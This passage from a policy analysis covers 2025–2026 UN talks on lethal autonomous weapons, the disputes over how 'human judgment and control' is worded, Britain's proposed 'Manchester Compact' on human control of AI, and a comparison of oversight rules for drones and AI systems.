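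The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the final session, the draft spelled this out in four parts, which Bonnie Docherty listed in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026): a responsible chain of command oversees the weapon; people limit its targets, area, duration and number of attacks; only a human can change its mission; and someone can deactivate it.

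The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the delegates disagreed about how much of this has to happen during an attack. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon was operating. Singapore's delegate wanted to drop that requirement because in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a human probably couldn't intervene meaningfully.

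Israel's delegate wanted to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment", because some readers might take the older phrase to mean continuous human control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". Bangladesh warned that control that people exercise only indirectly could become "merely remote or procedural".

The ICRC took a position between these. Its delegate asked for control over the weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not for direct control over the weapon. The ICRC therefore regarded the listed measures as a minimum that no state should treat as optional, whereas Canada's delegate didn't consider them cumulative obligations.

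The final text requires "control and human judgment" and describes how people exercise them. Türkiye recorded its understanding that this doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. No delegation had to accept that reading, but it fits the direction of the edits. It would allow an attack in which the operator can't intervene, if someone set adequate limits beforehand.

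On the last day of the UN talks, the United States and Russia secured several cuts to the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethics among the cuts. According to IANS, the two delegations also removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack.

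Losing the review requirement took a person out of the loop, but the loss of the predictability requirement may matter more, because a commander who sets limits in advance has to know how the weapon will behave within them. The ICRC (2026) had defended the predictability requirement for a similar reason, linking it to the ban on attacks whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. The chair told delegates that the final text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its likely effects (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

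### The November conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Early on 21 November, they gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Anews reports that the experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

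Most governments wanted more. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said more than 95 countries spoke in favor of a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations at a UN General Assembly committee. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian.

Their main argument was that existing law leaves too much undecided. Austria's delegate had told a preparatory meeting in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and attacks for which nobody is held responsible, and called for binding limits before armies grow used to the weapons. Supporters also wanted rules that the experts' text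 lacks. In addition to its proposed ban on weapons that target people, the ICRC (2026) proposed allowing autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature. This would permit an attack on a tank but not on a house that soldiers are using, because they may have left by the time the weapon arrives. Stop Killer Robots (2026) worried that the talks had come to treat human control only as a matter of legal compliance, leaving out the ethical objection to machines that kill people.

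The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, also drawing on The Guardian, adds that South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. It also lists European and NATO states as supporting or open to a protocol, so some governments may have been willing to discuss a protocol without committing to it.

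The opponents' main reason was that the law of war already applies to these weapons. Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The claim about reducing harm resembles Arkin's argument for military robots, and both lack figures to support them. Letting each state decide would also allow a state to choose a form of control that has no effect.

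The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so any of them could block a treaty mandate. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia stalled deliberately, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States had proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate, and Docherty replied that states can conclude a whole treaty in 15 months. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews.

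### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November, nine days after the conference, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His concern went beyond weapons to a tipping point at which, he warned, AI improves itself without human direction. "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

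The proposal creates no duties yet, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter (December 2026). The proposal's effect will depend on what "control" means. If a person must be able to correct every action, it would rule out MonoRace, whose motor commands last two thousandths of a second. If people must set the goals and limits and be able to shut the system down, a parcel company could comply without anyone watching a flight. At the weapons talks, Britain's delegate took a view close to the second reading, describing direct human control as only one part of the controls a state might need.

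### Presence, powers and proof

| Rule | Who must be present | What people must be able to do | What proof it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Someone assigned to oversee the system | Understand, override and stop it | Tests and documents on the system, but no hit rate for overseers |
| EU drone rules | A remote pilot, unless the authority approves an autonomous operation | Change the drone's course at any time | From a declaration to an outside check, depending on the risk |
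| US Part 107 | One remote pilot per drone, without a waiver | Redirect or land the drone | A knowledge test for the pilot |
| Directive 3000.09 | Someone who decides to use the weapon | Judge its use, and intervene if it misbehaves | Realistic tests and, for most weapons, senior review |
| Experts' text on weapons | Nobody continuously, on Türkiye's reading | Control the weapon's use and understand its effects | Legal review, without the deleted test of predictability |
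| British proposal | Not yet specified | Keep control of AI | Independent checks, still to be agreed |

Part 107, the US rule for small drones, is the easiest of the three for an inattentive supervisor to satisfy, because it requires a pilot and a working command link. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more demanding because oversight has to be effective, but a provider could meet it with good documents and without measuring what overseers catch. The European drone rules come closest to requiring proof that supervision works, at least for riskier flights.

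The type of rule also determines what the company can do with its test results. Suppose its trials show that supervisors never prevent a collision with a wall and that an on-board monitor nearly always does. Under a rule that requires proof, the company can submit those results and ask to replace the supervisor with the monitor. If the rule requires presence instead, the company has to install the monitor and keep paying the supervisor, who remains legally responsible for the flight.
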